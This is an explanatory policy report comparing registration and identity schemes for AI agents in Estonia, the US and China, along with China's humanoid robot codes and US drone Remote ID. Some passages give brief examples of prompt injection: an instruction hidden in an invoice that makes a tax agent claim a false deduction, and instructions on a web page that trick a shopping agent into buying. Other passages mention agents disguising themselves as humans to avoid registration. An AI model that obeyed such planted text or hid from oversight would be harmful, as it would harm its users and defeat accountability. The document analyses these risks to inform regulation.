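Suppose Kadri's agent has a code, a key and a mandate, and submits an income tax return that claims a €4,000 deduction she isn't entitled to. The tax board knows whom to contact and that she had authorised an agent to file. It doesn't know whether she asked for the deduction, the model made it up, or someone had hidden an instruction in one of her invoices. To find out, it would need the agent's records, which Kadri or the provider would have to supply.

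The board would also struggle to spot a faulty product. If the same assistant made the same mistake for 500 people, the codes would lead to 500 taxpayers but not show that they had all used the same software. Recording the product and version with each submission would solve this if somebody kept the entry accurate. Estonia may yet add such a record, since RIA's project is to work out what services need to know about agents and the people or organisations responsible for them.

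Giving each agent its own key under the shared code would also let Kadri stop one agent at a time. If her email agent misbehaved, she could cancel its key and leave the tax agent running, whereas with one shared key she would have to stop both.

### Whether people have to use it

Registration appears to be voluntary. Both Daily Baltic and Teige describe a measure that would let people register a code, and neither mentions a duty to do so or a penalty for sending out an unregistered agent.

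This weakens the bill's first aim of showing whether a person or an agent acted. If Kadri's agent code comes with a secure key, an action under it is good evidence that software was involved, but an action under her personal code is much weaker evidence that she acted herself, because she could have given her login to an agent. A service could forbid automated use of personal logins, but it would have to detect agents that ignored the ban.

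However, people would have a selfish reason to register, which many registry proposals don't offer. With a code and a mandate, Kadri could let software handle her tax return without giving it access to her bank account and health records. That benefit depends on which services accept mandates for agents. If the tax board does and her bank doesn't, she will still be tempted to give the agent her bank login.

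The code would also do little outside Estonia's own systems. Vahtras justified state regulation partly by citing agents that find cheap flights, choose a seat and pay with the user's credit card. A foreign airline has little reason to consult an Estonian register, and the code wouldn't limit what an agent can charge to a card. The scheme suits tax returns, permits and prescriptions much better, because the services that handle them already use personal codes and check mandates.

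## The US bill to register companies that provide agents

US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would register the companies that supply agent software, whereas Estonia's code would identify the people who delegate tasks to it. Warner published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July as S. 5051.

The bill is mainly about competition. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes the worry that a large platform's own shopping assistant might serve the platform at the customer's expense. Warner wants customers to be able to use an agent of their choice on these platforms, and the registry is meant to keep out agents that would abuse this access. He has promoted a similar idea for social media since 2019. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also supported the latest version of his social media bill,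 the U.S. Senate's *S. 1634* (2025). It covered platforms with more than 100 million monthly US users, according to PolicyRisk's *ACCESS Act of 2025*.

The introduced bill, S. 5051, appears to differ little from the draft text of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). According to the U.S. Senate's official record, S. 5051 has the same long title and length (25 pages) as the draft and cites the same existing laws. The two may differ on one duty. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a July summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, includes a duty for agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation, which is not on the draft's list of duties. This may only be a paraphrase of the draft's instruction to make agents' requests verifiable.

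### Registration in exchange for access

The draft defines a "custodial user agent" as a software agent that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform for them, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The definition doesn't mention AI, so a script that reorders coffee every month could qualify, and nobody would have to decide how advanced a program must be to count as an AI agent.

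Suppose Dana wants a start-up's agent to do her shopping on a marketplace with 80 million US customers. At present the marketplace may try to block the agent, and some disputes over unwelcome agents have gone to court. The draft bill would require the marketplace to maintain a software interface through which her agent could place orders and change her settings on the same terms as Dana. The requirement would apply to any platform that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one of the previous 12 months.

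The marketplace could charge for heavy use. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, an explanation of the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. The fee would have to be proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. If the marketplace has its own shopping assistant, it would have to give competing agents an equivalent interface.

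In return, the start-up has to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, and its agents have to meet certain duties to their users. The right of access is a better incentive than Werbach's cap on liability, because almost any company that sells a consumer agent would want access to the largest shops and social networks. However, the right is only useful if it is enforced, and Goodman notes that the EU has found it difficult to enforce similar access duties against Apple and Meta.

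### From self-attestation to deregistration

The start-up would have to register before its agents used the interface. The FTC could let it register by self-attestation, in which the company itself declares that it meets the requirements. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

A start-up that registered on 1 March might therefore wait until 28 August for the result, and the draft leaves open whether its agents could use the interface in the meantime. Read literally, the draft makes access depend on registration rather than on a successful evaluation, so they could. That would conflict with the purpose Warner's office gives for the registry, keeping out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, because such an app could collect a lot of data in six months. The office's example is "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app that collected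 Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

Companies could also seek certification from independent bodies, which would publish standards at least as strict as the law's and check periodically that companies met them. A certificate would create a "rebuttable presumption" of compliance, so the FTC would assume that the company had met its duties until evidence showed otherwise. For example, if Dana's agent kept choosing a brand that pays the start-up a commission, payment records and a list of cheaper offers the agent had passed over could overturn the presumption, even if the start-up were certified. The advantage of certification may be modest, because the FTC would normally have to prove its case against an uncertified company too.

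The test of a certifier's independence is fairly loose. The FTC couldn't approve a certifier if a single agent company or platform controlled it, or if one such company provided most of its revenue. But a certifier that earned a tenth of its income from each of ten agent companies would pass, despite its obvious incentive to please all ten.

The marketplace could turn an agent away if the provider hadn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud or if Dana had withdrawn her consent. It could also refuse an agent that failed its security standards, but it would have to report the refusal to the FTC, explain it and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days in the draft. The provider could appeal to the FTC, and the marketplace's report would become public without personal or commercially sensitive details. People could use these reports to see which companies'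 agents cause trouble, but they might not be able to use the registry for this, since the draft doesn't specify what an entry should contain or require the FTC to publish the registry.

The FTC could deregister a provider that breached its duties, or whose agents did. Because the bill registers companies rather than individual products, this would end the right of access for all the provider's products, including those that worked properly, and the FTC might hesitate to do that to a company with millions of customers. Fines are easier to scale because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. At an illustrative $500 per violation, a company whose fault exposed the data of 40,000 people would pay $20 million, while a start-up whose fault affected 200 people would pay $100,000.

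### Who would have to register

The draft bill would not require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, although CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that it would. A company would register once, however many agents it offered. The marketplace could learn from the registry that the start-up was in good standing, but not which product or running copy had placed an order. It would know whom the agent was acting for only because Dana has an account there and has authorised the agent to use it.

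A person who runs an agent only for their own use also counts as a provider. If Dana installs free agent software on her laptop and connects it to the marketplace's interface, she has to register with a federal agency and make sure her agent respects her own interests. The draft has no exemption or simpler procedure for people like her, although the FTC could make self-attestation easy.

| Agent | Who would have to register under the draft |
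|---|---|
| The start-up's shopping agent, which uses the marketplace's interface | The start-up |
| Free software that Dana runs for herself, which uses the same interface | Dana |
| An agent that opens the marketplace's ordinary website in Dana's browser and clicks the buttons | Nobody |
| An agent that buys only from small online shops | Nobody |
| An agent that breaks into a company's network | Nobody |

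The bill's most important gap is its treatment of browser agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. The bill is written as if agents will connect through a separate interface, where platforms can impose security requirements and cut them off. A company that didn't want to register could keep sending its agents through the ordinary website.

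The marketplace might be able to refuse such an agent, because the draft lets platforms deny access to any custodial user agent whose provider hasn't registered. But it would first have to notice that Dana's clicks came from software. An agent that disguises itself as a human might not count as a custodial user agent, because the definition covers only software that acts in a transparent way. If so, the registration requirement and the duty of loyalty would apply only to providers whose agents act transparently.

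Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner cited the Hugging Face breach when he introduced the bill. But no user had authorised those agents to act on a platform, so the registry would not have included them on that basis.

### Records and borrowed authority

Most of the duties concern loyalty and privacy. An agent mustn't benefit at its user's expense, go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations, or use the user's data for advertising. Users can't waive these protections in a contract. Two other duties would make it easier to trace what an agent has done.

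The first requirement is to keep real-time records of the agent's actions and show them to the user on request. If Dana found an unexpected $300 charge, she could check what the agent ordered and when. The draft gives the seller no similar right, and it exempts records the user has told the agent to delete. Someone who used an agent to post fake reviews could have it delete its records of them, although the platform would still have its own logs.

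Under the second rule, an agent would need the user's express and specific permission before handing a task to another company's agent, which would then have the same duties. For example, Dana's shopping agent would have to ask her before having a travel company's agent book her a hotel, and she could later withdraw her permission. The rule seems not to cover helpers that the agent's own provider runs, so her agent could divide a task among 100 of them without asking her, but the records would have to show which helper did what.

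For any of this to work, the marketplace needs a way to check an agent's claims automatically. The draft gives NIST, the federal standards body, 180 days after enactment to identify open protocols, or publish model standards where none exist, for four tasks:

- issuing credentials that limit what an agent may do and that the user can revoke
- verifying an agent's identity and registration status
- communicating a revocation in real time and putting it into effect
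- creating records of an agent's actions that others can audit.

The second task would partly make up for the registry's lack of detail, because an agent might have to prove its own identity as well as its provider's registration. It is also the least settled, since NIST was still consulting the public on the basics of agent identity in February. Another problem with the timetable is that platforms would have to give competing providers the documentation for their interfaces within 120 days of enactment, up to 60 days before NIST had to choose the protocols.

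### Liability, audits and the FTC

The bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how the user, seller, platform and provider should share a loss. Davis Wright Tremaine illustrates this with the request "book a good hotel in New York". If Dana gives her agent that request and it chooses a hotel that costs far more than she expected, the bill doesn't determine who pays. The same is true if a seller hides instructions on a web page that trick the agent into buying something. The start-up could have a valid registration and certificate in both cases.

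The draft's main response is a working group of nine federal bodies, including the FTC, the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The group would propose ways to prevent harm from agents that act through "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". But it would cover only harm to businesses and the government, not to people like Dana, and the draft sets no deadline for its proposals. Dana could complain to the FTC that the agent had ignored her reasonable expectations. The draft doesn't give her a right to sue under the Act, so she would have to rely on existing consumer and contract law to recover her money.

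Goodman doubts that anyone can yet audit agents the way the bill requires. She argues that the scheme needs reliable records of what an agent did and why, and that an AI model's own account of its reasoning isn't dependable enough. When several agents interact, it may also be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them.

The draft asks only for records of actions, which are much easier to produce than reliable explanations. A log can show that Dana's agent bought headphones for $90 when a similar pair cost $70. It would be harder for the FTC to decide whether the agent was disloyal. The agent may have favoured a seller that pays its provider, or inferred from past purchases that Dana cares about sound quality. Goodman expects honest mistakes of this kind to be hard to tell apart from self-dealing. Payment records might reveal a commission, but they wouldn't reveal that a model had learned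 to prefer certain brands.

Goodman replies to her own objection that a law can be ahead of the technology if institutions are strong enough to force progress, and that Congress could support the development of auditing methods and standards. Her argument is plausible for records and revocation, where engineers know roughly what they need to build, but less convincing for the duty of loyalty, because people often don't know exactly what they want until they see the options.

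She also questions whether the FTC is independent enough to run the registry. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. A company that lost its registration would lose its right of access to every large platform, so a president could pressure the FTC to punish a critic or protect an ally. Independent certifiers would be only a partial safeguard, because the FTC would decide which ones to recognise.

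### The House bill and the prospects of both

On 9 September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It deals with agents inside an organisation's own network. Employees may have started these agents, or suppliers may have built them into other software, without telling anyone. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a release from Gottheimer's office, NIST would write standards for finding these agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them and cutting off their access.

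Each organisation would keep its own continuous, machine-readable inventory, so there would be many private lists instead of one federal registry. The emphasis on finding agents is an advantage over schemes that rely on people to declare them. The standards would also call for more than the supplier's word as proof of who built an agent, while Warner's draft would let a company start with self-attestation.

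Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that NIST would have a year after enactment to produce the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies would have to apply them, and companies bidding for federal contracts would face pressure to do the same. The bill's supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks and two companies that sell services based on internet domain names, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Infoblox praised the bill for promoting standards built on the domain name system. Such standards would probably also benefit its business.

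Neither bill is law. The Senate sent Warner's bill to its Commerce Committee. He introduced it without a co-sponsor, although his 2025 bill on social media had one from each party. Sabin observed in September that AI bills had made little progress in this Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

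## China's identity codes for software agents

China has begun to give individual agents identity codes, whereas Warner's bill would register a company once for all the agents it offers. The codes come from GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven national documents that China's market regulator presented on 26 June 2026. The series covers how agents from different companies should identify themselves, find one another and work together. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes it as the country's first national standard on connecting agents.

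Suppose a pump factory in Suzhou uses a purchasing agent, which it gets from a software company, to order steel from a mill's sales agent. Each part of the series covers a different aspect of that order:

| Part | Subject | In the steel order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | Who does what: users, agents, registration services, directories and tools |
| 2 | Identity code | The purchasing agent's number |
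| 3 | Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and checks |
| 4 | Agent description | An entry such as "buys industrial steel" |
| 5 | Agent discovery | Finding sales agents that offer the right steel |
| 6 | Agent interaction | Negotiating with one sales agent or with several at once |
| 7 | Tool invocation | Looking up prices in an outside database |

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) argues that companies spend too much on connecting incompatible agents. Foreign protocols for this exist, such as Google's A2A, but the ministry sees no consensus on them and thinks they don't fully meet the industry's needs.

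### What the code contains

Under Part 2, registration services assign the codes. The ministry says each code "corresponds exclusively to one single agent" and describes the code as hierarchical, but doesn't list its fields.

*Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely layout for the code. Like Drake's proposal, it is an Internet-Draft. It was written by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and expired in August 2026. It shares the term "agent identity code" with the standard and divides the system into almost the same five domains, but it isn't the text of the standard. According to the draft, the code may identify the registration centre, the provider, the agent and the instance, and end with a check code.

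The draft doesn't give the length of each field. An invented code with this layout might be 12-0345-0678-02-08:

| Digits | Field | Meaning in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Registration centre | The service that registered the agent |
| 0345 | Provider | The software company |
| 0678 | Agent | The company's purchasing agent |
| 02 | Instance | The copy that works for the pump factory |
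| 08 | Check code | A number calculated from the other digits |

The check code catches typing errors. Suppose the rule is to read the first twelve digits as one number, divide it by 97 and keep the remainder. Dividing 120,345,067,802 by 97 leaves 8, so the identity code ends in 08. If a clerk types 0354 instead of 0345, the remainder is 57, which doesn't match the 08, and the software rejects the code. A forger can do the same calculation, so the agent still needs a credential to prove that the code is its own.

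Unlike Estonia's code, a code with these fields would help to expose a faulty product, because all the orders the product placed would share the digits 0345-0678. But the digits would not identify the pump factory, as Estonia's code would, so the mill would have to learn whom the agent was buying for from the order itself or from the software company.

### From application to revocation

Part 3 covers an agent's registration and everything that happens to its identity afterwards. The software company applies to a registration service, which verifies the agent. If the agent passes, the service opens an account for it, assigns its code and issues its credentials.

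The ministry doesn't explain what the service verifies, although this determines how far a code can be trusted. *ACPs* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same protocols, proposes an identity check, a submission of facts about the agent and a "compliance review". Checking only the company's business licence could take minutes, while testing whether the agent follows its instructions might take weeks, but the mill would learn much more from an approval based on such a test.

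The software company then publishes a description of what the agent can do, linked to its identity code. When the factory runs short of steel, the purchasing agent queries a discovery service, receives a ranked list of sales agents and picks the mill's.

Under the Chinese standards, the two agents have to present credentials and authenticate each other before they discuss steel. On the ordinary web, a shop's site proves its identity to the visitor's browser, but the visitor usually proves nothing until they log in. With two agents, the mill's agent might send a random number for the purchasing agent to sign with its secret key, check the signature, and ask a verification service whether the credential is still valid. The purchasing agent would run the same checks on the mill's agent, which protects the factory from paying a deposit to a fake sales agent.

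The ministry says an agent's access and permissions depend on its credentials and the result of authentication, but somebody still has to set the limits, such as how much steel the agent may order.

Suppose the purchasing agent develops a fault and sends the mill the same order 30 times in an hour. The registration service can suspend the agent's identity, so that other agents refuse to deal with it, and reactivate the identity once the software company has fixed the fault. If the company can't or won't fix it, the service can revoke the identity. The 2026 draft separates the management of codes and credentials, so if a thief steals the agent's key, the service can cancel the stolen credential and issue a new one, and the agent keeps its code and history.

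Suspension and revocation give registration services considerable power over companies whose business depends on these connections. Warner's draft would give a provider time to fix a security problem and a right to appeal to the FTC. The ministry's explanation doesn't mention who may order a suspension or how a company could contest one.

### Guidance now, compulsory codes later

GB/Z 185-2026 is a guidance document, as its "GB/Z" prefix shows. China marks recommended standards "GB/T" and mandatory ones "GB". The guidance does not require any company to obtain an identity code, and the requirement for mutual authentication applies only to those who choose to follow the series.

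Securities Times' *智能体互联“国标”发布* (2026) reports that Zhu Meina, a standards official at the regulator, said it would make the identity-code standard mandatory "at an appropriate time". She said that starting with guidance accommodates several technical approaches and leaves room for trial and error. According to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, which follows Chinese standards on behalf of European industry, the authorities first plan to recruit organisations to test the standards and gather enough practical feedback.

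China doesn't seem likely to make identity codes mandatory soon. The day after the press conference, the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) commissioned 29 mandatory standards. One will set basic security requirements for agent applications, on an 18-month timetable that would end in late December 2027. None of the 29 is about identity codes.

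Pilots began before the regulator published the series. Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that a first group of 27 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, received approval to test the protocols in December 2025. Securities Times reported that more than 50 companies were running pilots by late June. Registration services have since issued the first codes, including more than 2,000 for agents in key industries, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), which relayed a state television report on 23 July.

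Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, opened its own agent identifier and identity network to the public in October. On 4 November, CAICT and 19 other organisations released a voluntary convention on agents, in which they promise better ways to verify agents and connect them across platforms. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among the companies that took part. Neither the opening of the network nor the convention made the codes compulsory.

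The China Electronics Standardization Institute, rather than CAICT, led the work on GB/Z 185-2026. If CAICT's network and the GB/Z 185-2026 system issue incompatible identifiers, a company might need both. *智能体互联网从概念走向落地* (Zhu Yanran, 2026) reports that Han Xia, who helps lead an advisory committee at the ministry, still listed the lack of unified identifier and protocol standards as a problem in July, after the series had come out.

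### The May policy and the labelling rules

The codes are part of a wider plan. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation of the policy.

The policy calls on officials to "explore" registration platforms where people could look up an agent's developer, interfaces, method of deployment and compliance certificates. Such platforms would provide a much fuller public record than Warner's draft requires, but the policy does not commit anyone to building them. It also calls for wider use of the interconnection standards and supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

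The government would regulate an agent more or less strictly depending on where the agent works and what it could affect. In sensitive sectors, the authorities would decide which uses to permit and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses such as office work and entertainment, they would rely mainly on companies' own assessments, reports and platform rules. Identity codes would make recalls easier. If a hospital's scheduling agent had a dangerous fault, the authorities could look up the other registered copies and suspend them, instead of depending on the provider's customer list.

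China already has binding rules on AI-generated content. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to put visible or audible labels on much of the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Providers must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata that includes their name or code and a reference number for the content. The European Union's marking rules also combine signals for people with signals for machines. In China, online platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users when they find one. Neither Chinese label would do much to identify the purchasing agent, because a payment or a click isn't content. If the agent wrote the mill a letter, the label could reveal which company's AI had generated it, but not which running copy had sent it or for which customer.

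### One code for one agent

The rule that each code belongs to one agent is clear only if everyone agrees on what counts as one agent. Suppose the software company has 300 customers, each running a copy of the purchasing agent. If the product counts as the agent, all 300 copies share a code, and the mill can't tell the pump factory's copy from a competitor's. If each copy counts as an agent, the company needs 300 codes. The instance field in the draft by Liu and colleagues is a sensible compromise, because the copies would share some digits and differ in others. But the draft makes the field optional, so a registration service could leave it out.

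Unauthorised copies are harder to deal with. Registration services can avoid issuing a code twice, but a thief who copies the agent and its key can still use the same code on another server. A verification service might detect the same code in Suzhou and Chengdu at once, but the software company could have a good reason to run the agent in both cities. A security chip, as in Drake's scheme, would be a better defence, but it would tie the agent to particular hardware.

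Part 3 allows a provider to update an agent's registration, which raises the question of how long a verification remains meaningful. Suppose the software company registers its agent in February, replaces the model in March and rewrites the instructions in April. If the agent keeps its identity code, the mill can still connect it with past orders, but most of the program that the registration service verified is gone. If every update required another verification, a company that updated its agent weekly would need 52 a year. The directory could instead show the current version and the date of the last verification next to a permanent code, so the mill could decide whether the check was recent enough.

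The rule is hardest to apply to short-lived agents. If the purchasing agent started 100 helpers to compare offers and each one needed a code, 20 such tasks would require as many codes as the first batch contained. The registration service would also have to verify each helper in less time than the helper needed to do its job.

Registering only the agents that deal directly with outsiders would avoid this, and would suit a standard for connecting different companies' systems. The purchasing agent would present its code to the mill, and its helpers would not need codes. If a helper misread a price, the code would lead the mill to the software company, which would need records showing which helper was at fault. A helper that contacted the mill directly would have to register or borrow the purchasing agent's code. If it borrowed the code, the mill couldn't tell the two agents apart.

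### The case for taking part

Companies have a commercial reason to register even while the codes are voluntary. An agent without a code can't pass mutual authentication, so the agents of companies that follow the standards should refuse to deal with it. If enough large buyers adopt the standards, a steel mill that wants their orders will register its sales agent. This incentive resembles the right of access in Warner's bill, except that access depends on other companies' willingness to connect rather than on forcing reluctant platforms to open their interfaces.

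Small companies could gain the most. According to Securities Times, Fan Kefeng of the standardisation institute expects common descriptions and discovery methods to lower the technical barriers they face. A small mill could build one connection for all its customers' agents instead of a separate one for each. This is plausible, since common standards have had that effect in other industries. But the officials who presented a working prototype and pilots as evidence in June didn't report how much money anyone had saved.

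The one-to-one codes make agents easier to trace, but they do less than the ministry suggests when it says they ensure traceability "from the outset". A code lets the mill quickly trace a bad order to the company behind the agent. As in Estonia, finding out what went wrong would also take reliable records of what the agents did, and Zhu Meina said in June that standards for auditing agents were still to come.

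### Foreign companies and the state

SESEC warns that all agents operating in China may soon need an identifier that meets Chinese standards. The regulator has given no date, so "soon" may be too strong, and a mandatory standard could cover only some agents, but the concern is reasonable. A European travel company whose agent books hotels in Shanghai might have to register with a Chinese service, pass its verification and support Chinese protocols alongside those it uses elsewhere. This would be a nuisance if verification required only the company's name and address, but some companies might leave the market if they had to disclose details of their models or give access to their records.

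China also wants other countries to use the series. Yicai reports that an English translation is public, that Russian and Arabic versions will follow, and that the promoters plan to work with South-East Asian countries. SESEC thinks China will very probably propose its protocols to international standards bodies. If those bodies adopted them, foreign companies might be able to use one identifier in many countries, but Chinese companies would have a head start in building products around it. Otherwise, companies could face separate Chinese and Western systems, a split that Geopolitechs compares to the fragmentation of the internet.

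For people in China, the greater worry is how much the state could see. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed that an agent's identifier be based on the identity of its owner, a person or company, and issued by trusted bodies such as telecom operators. They also proposed a central server to manage lower-level registration servers. China's main telecom operators are state-owned and register phone numbers under customers' real names, so an identifier based on a phone number could let the authorities identify the agent's owner.

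Each agent would also present the same code to everyone it dealt with, whereas Hadfield and colleagues propose pseudonyms. If agents consulted a verification service before every conversation, the service could log who deals with whom. The ministry's explanation does not mention short-lived credentials, which would reduce such logging, or an escrow for principals' names.

The 2026 draft recommends privacy controls for monitoring data but leaves the security of the whole system to other proposals. The danger is probably small for now, because the first 2,000 codes went to agents in key industries, and personal assistants aren't required to have one. It would grow considerably if a mandatory standard covered the assistants on people's phones.

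## Identifying physical machines: humanoid robots in China and drones in the United States

It is clearer what counts as one robot than what counts as one software agent, and a factory can stamp a number on every robot it builds. The number helps only if somebody can read it and look it up. People can identify a machine in public by a serial number in a register, a radio signal it broadcasts, or a sign that bystanders can see or hear. China is numbering its humanoid robots, and the United States requires most drones to broadcast a signal.

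### A 29-digit code for humanoid robots

In May 2026, a standards committee under China's industry ministry launched a platform that assigns an identity code to each humanoid robot. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the code has 29 digits: two for the country, four for the manufacturer, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot.

According to 陈 in *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了!*, the committee consulted more than 50 manufacturers. Each company had its own numbering system, which others couldn't interpret. The committee also worried about overheating batteries, robots' limbs hitting people, and companies blaming one another after an accident.

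The accompanying standard covers a robot's whole life, from manufacture to scrapping. CGTN describes its central rule as "no code, no market access", meaning that every humanoid robot sold or used in China must be registered. Manufacturers must recall robots that share a defect, and nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026) adds that a repairer needs authorisation to replace a key part, and must then link the code to the robot again and retest the robot. The robot's data must be erased before recycling.

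If a manufacturer had to recall one model because its knee motors could seize, all the affected robots would share their first 12 digits. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), the platform covers sales and maintenance as well as manufacturing, so it could help the manufacturer find those robots, as long as someone updated the record whenever one changed hands.

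By the launch, the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies. That was still the latest count in November, when IT Home's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026) repeated it. Chinese factories made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 alone, according to AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026). Many robots therefore probably had no code.

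### Whether the code is compulsory

Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) reports that only "group standards" had come out by June. In China, associations and similar bodies issue these standards, and companies choose whether to adopt them. A manufacturer that ignored the rule of "no code, no market access" might lose customers who followed the standard, but the standard alone couldn't keep its robots off the market.

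Making the group standard an industry standard would not have solved this. A 2023 draft of China's rules on industry standards, *行业标准管理办法（征求意见稿）*, treats such standards as voluntary and bars them from imposing licensing or registration requirements.

On 5 November 2026, the industry ministry proposed administrative measures that would require manufacturers to put a code on every robot. IT Home reports that the measures would cover industrial, service and specialised robots as well as humanoids. Manufacturers would have to follow GB/T 48541-2026, a draft national standard for robot codes. The standard is only a recommendation, but the measures would in effect make it binding. The ministry set 5 December as the deadline for comments, so the measures are not yet in force.

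CFi.CN's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026) describes how the proposed system would work. A manufacturer would obtain codes from an official platform, put one on each robot before it left the factory, and report the codes it had used within 20 working days. It could request up to three times as many codes as the number of robots it built the previous year, or more if it proved that it needed them. The platform would cancel any code that the manufacturer hadn't reported using by 31 January of the following year. These limits would make it harder to stockpile genuine, unused codes, which someone could use to pass off an unregistered robot as a registered one.

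Robots already on the market wouldn't need new codes; manufacturers would report their existing serial numbers instead. This is a sensible compromise, since nobody is likely to find and label every old factory arm, but it would leave many robots with numbers in incompatible formats for years.

### What a passer-by can learn from the code

Suppose a humanoid robot handing out leaflets in a Wuhan shopping centre knocks over a shopper, who breaks his wrist. Guangming Daily reports that anyone who meets a robot can scan its "ID card" with a phone to see the manufacturer, model and production date. But in June the Beijing government still described such cards as something expected in the future, so scanning may not work on every robot with a code. The ministry's draft would help because it requires a version of the code that people can read, as well as machine-readable and digitally stored versions.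 The code would also have to be visible, durable and hard to replace.

Mr Luo would learn from the scan who built the robot, but not who owned it or had sent it to hand out leaflets. He could ask the shopping centre. On a street, there might be nobody to ask except the manufacturer, which might not know who its customer was or might refuse to name them.

The code should be more useful to an investigator. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee, told Xinhua that without reliable real-time data it is hard to tell whether an accident resulted from a user's mistake or a product defect. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the platform records joint wear, battery status and the history of a robot's AI training. An investigator could use the code to find the robot's record and check whether a worn shoulder joint had made its arm swing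 too far. The record would help less if the joint was fine and the accident happened because someone had told the robot to hurry.

### Drones that broadcast their position

US rules used to require every small drone to display its registration number on the outside, but people could read it only from close up, as Pillard (2022) observes in *Brennan v. Dickson*. In January 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore adopted a rule on Remote ID, a radio message that a drone sends continuously from take-off until it shuts down. Anyone within range, which one estimate puts at about a mile, can receive the message with a suitable phone app.

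What a drone has to broadcast depends on its equipment:

| Drone | What it broadcasts | Where it may fly |
|---|---|---|
| Built with Remote ID | Its serial number, position, altitude and speed, the position and altitude of the control station, the time, and any emergency | Wherever other rules allow |
| Older drone with an added module | The same, but with the take-off point instead of the control station, and without emergencies | Within the pilot's sight |
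| Drone without Remote ID | Nothing | Within the pilot's sight, in an area that the FAA has approved for such flights |

The rule exempts military drones and doesn't apply to flights indoors, underground or inside a netted enclosure. It also exempts drones weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less that people fly only for recreation, because these don't have to be registered.

The message doesn't include anybody's name. The FAA keeps a register that links serial numbers to owners' names and contact details, and only authorised officials may search it. At first the FAA could share those details only when they were relevant to its own enforcement work. In September 2023 it widened its policy so that police forces and other agencies could receive them for their own investigations.

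The pilot's location is much less private. Suppose Elena flies a camera drone over a park in Ohio every Sunday, and a neighbour thinks she is filming his garden. He can't look up her name, but if her drone has built-in Remote ID, he can see on his phone where she is standing. This lets a police officer find her without consulting a register, but it also lets an angry neighbour find her. Since her drone broadcasts the same serial number on every flight, the neighbour can recognise it each week, much as shops could recognise an agent that had a permanent public code. The FAA may eventually let pilots broadcast a temporary session number instead.

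The required message also has no digital signature, so someone with a suitable transmitter could broadcast the serial number of Elena's drone, and a phone app couldn't tell from the message's contents alone that it was false.

### The constitutional challenge

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owns a company that sells drones, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the rule. He argued that it violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches by subjecting drone pilots to constant surveillance without a warrant. He also claimed that the FAA had made procedural mistakes in writing it.

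The court rejected both arguments in July 2022. Brennan had challenged the whole rule rather than a particular use of it, so he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every case. Judge Pillard, who wrote the opinion, doubted that outdoor drone flights were private at all. Government action counts as a search under the Constitution only if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and people who fly drones outdoors usually do so where others can see them.

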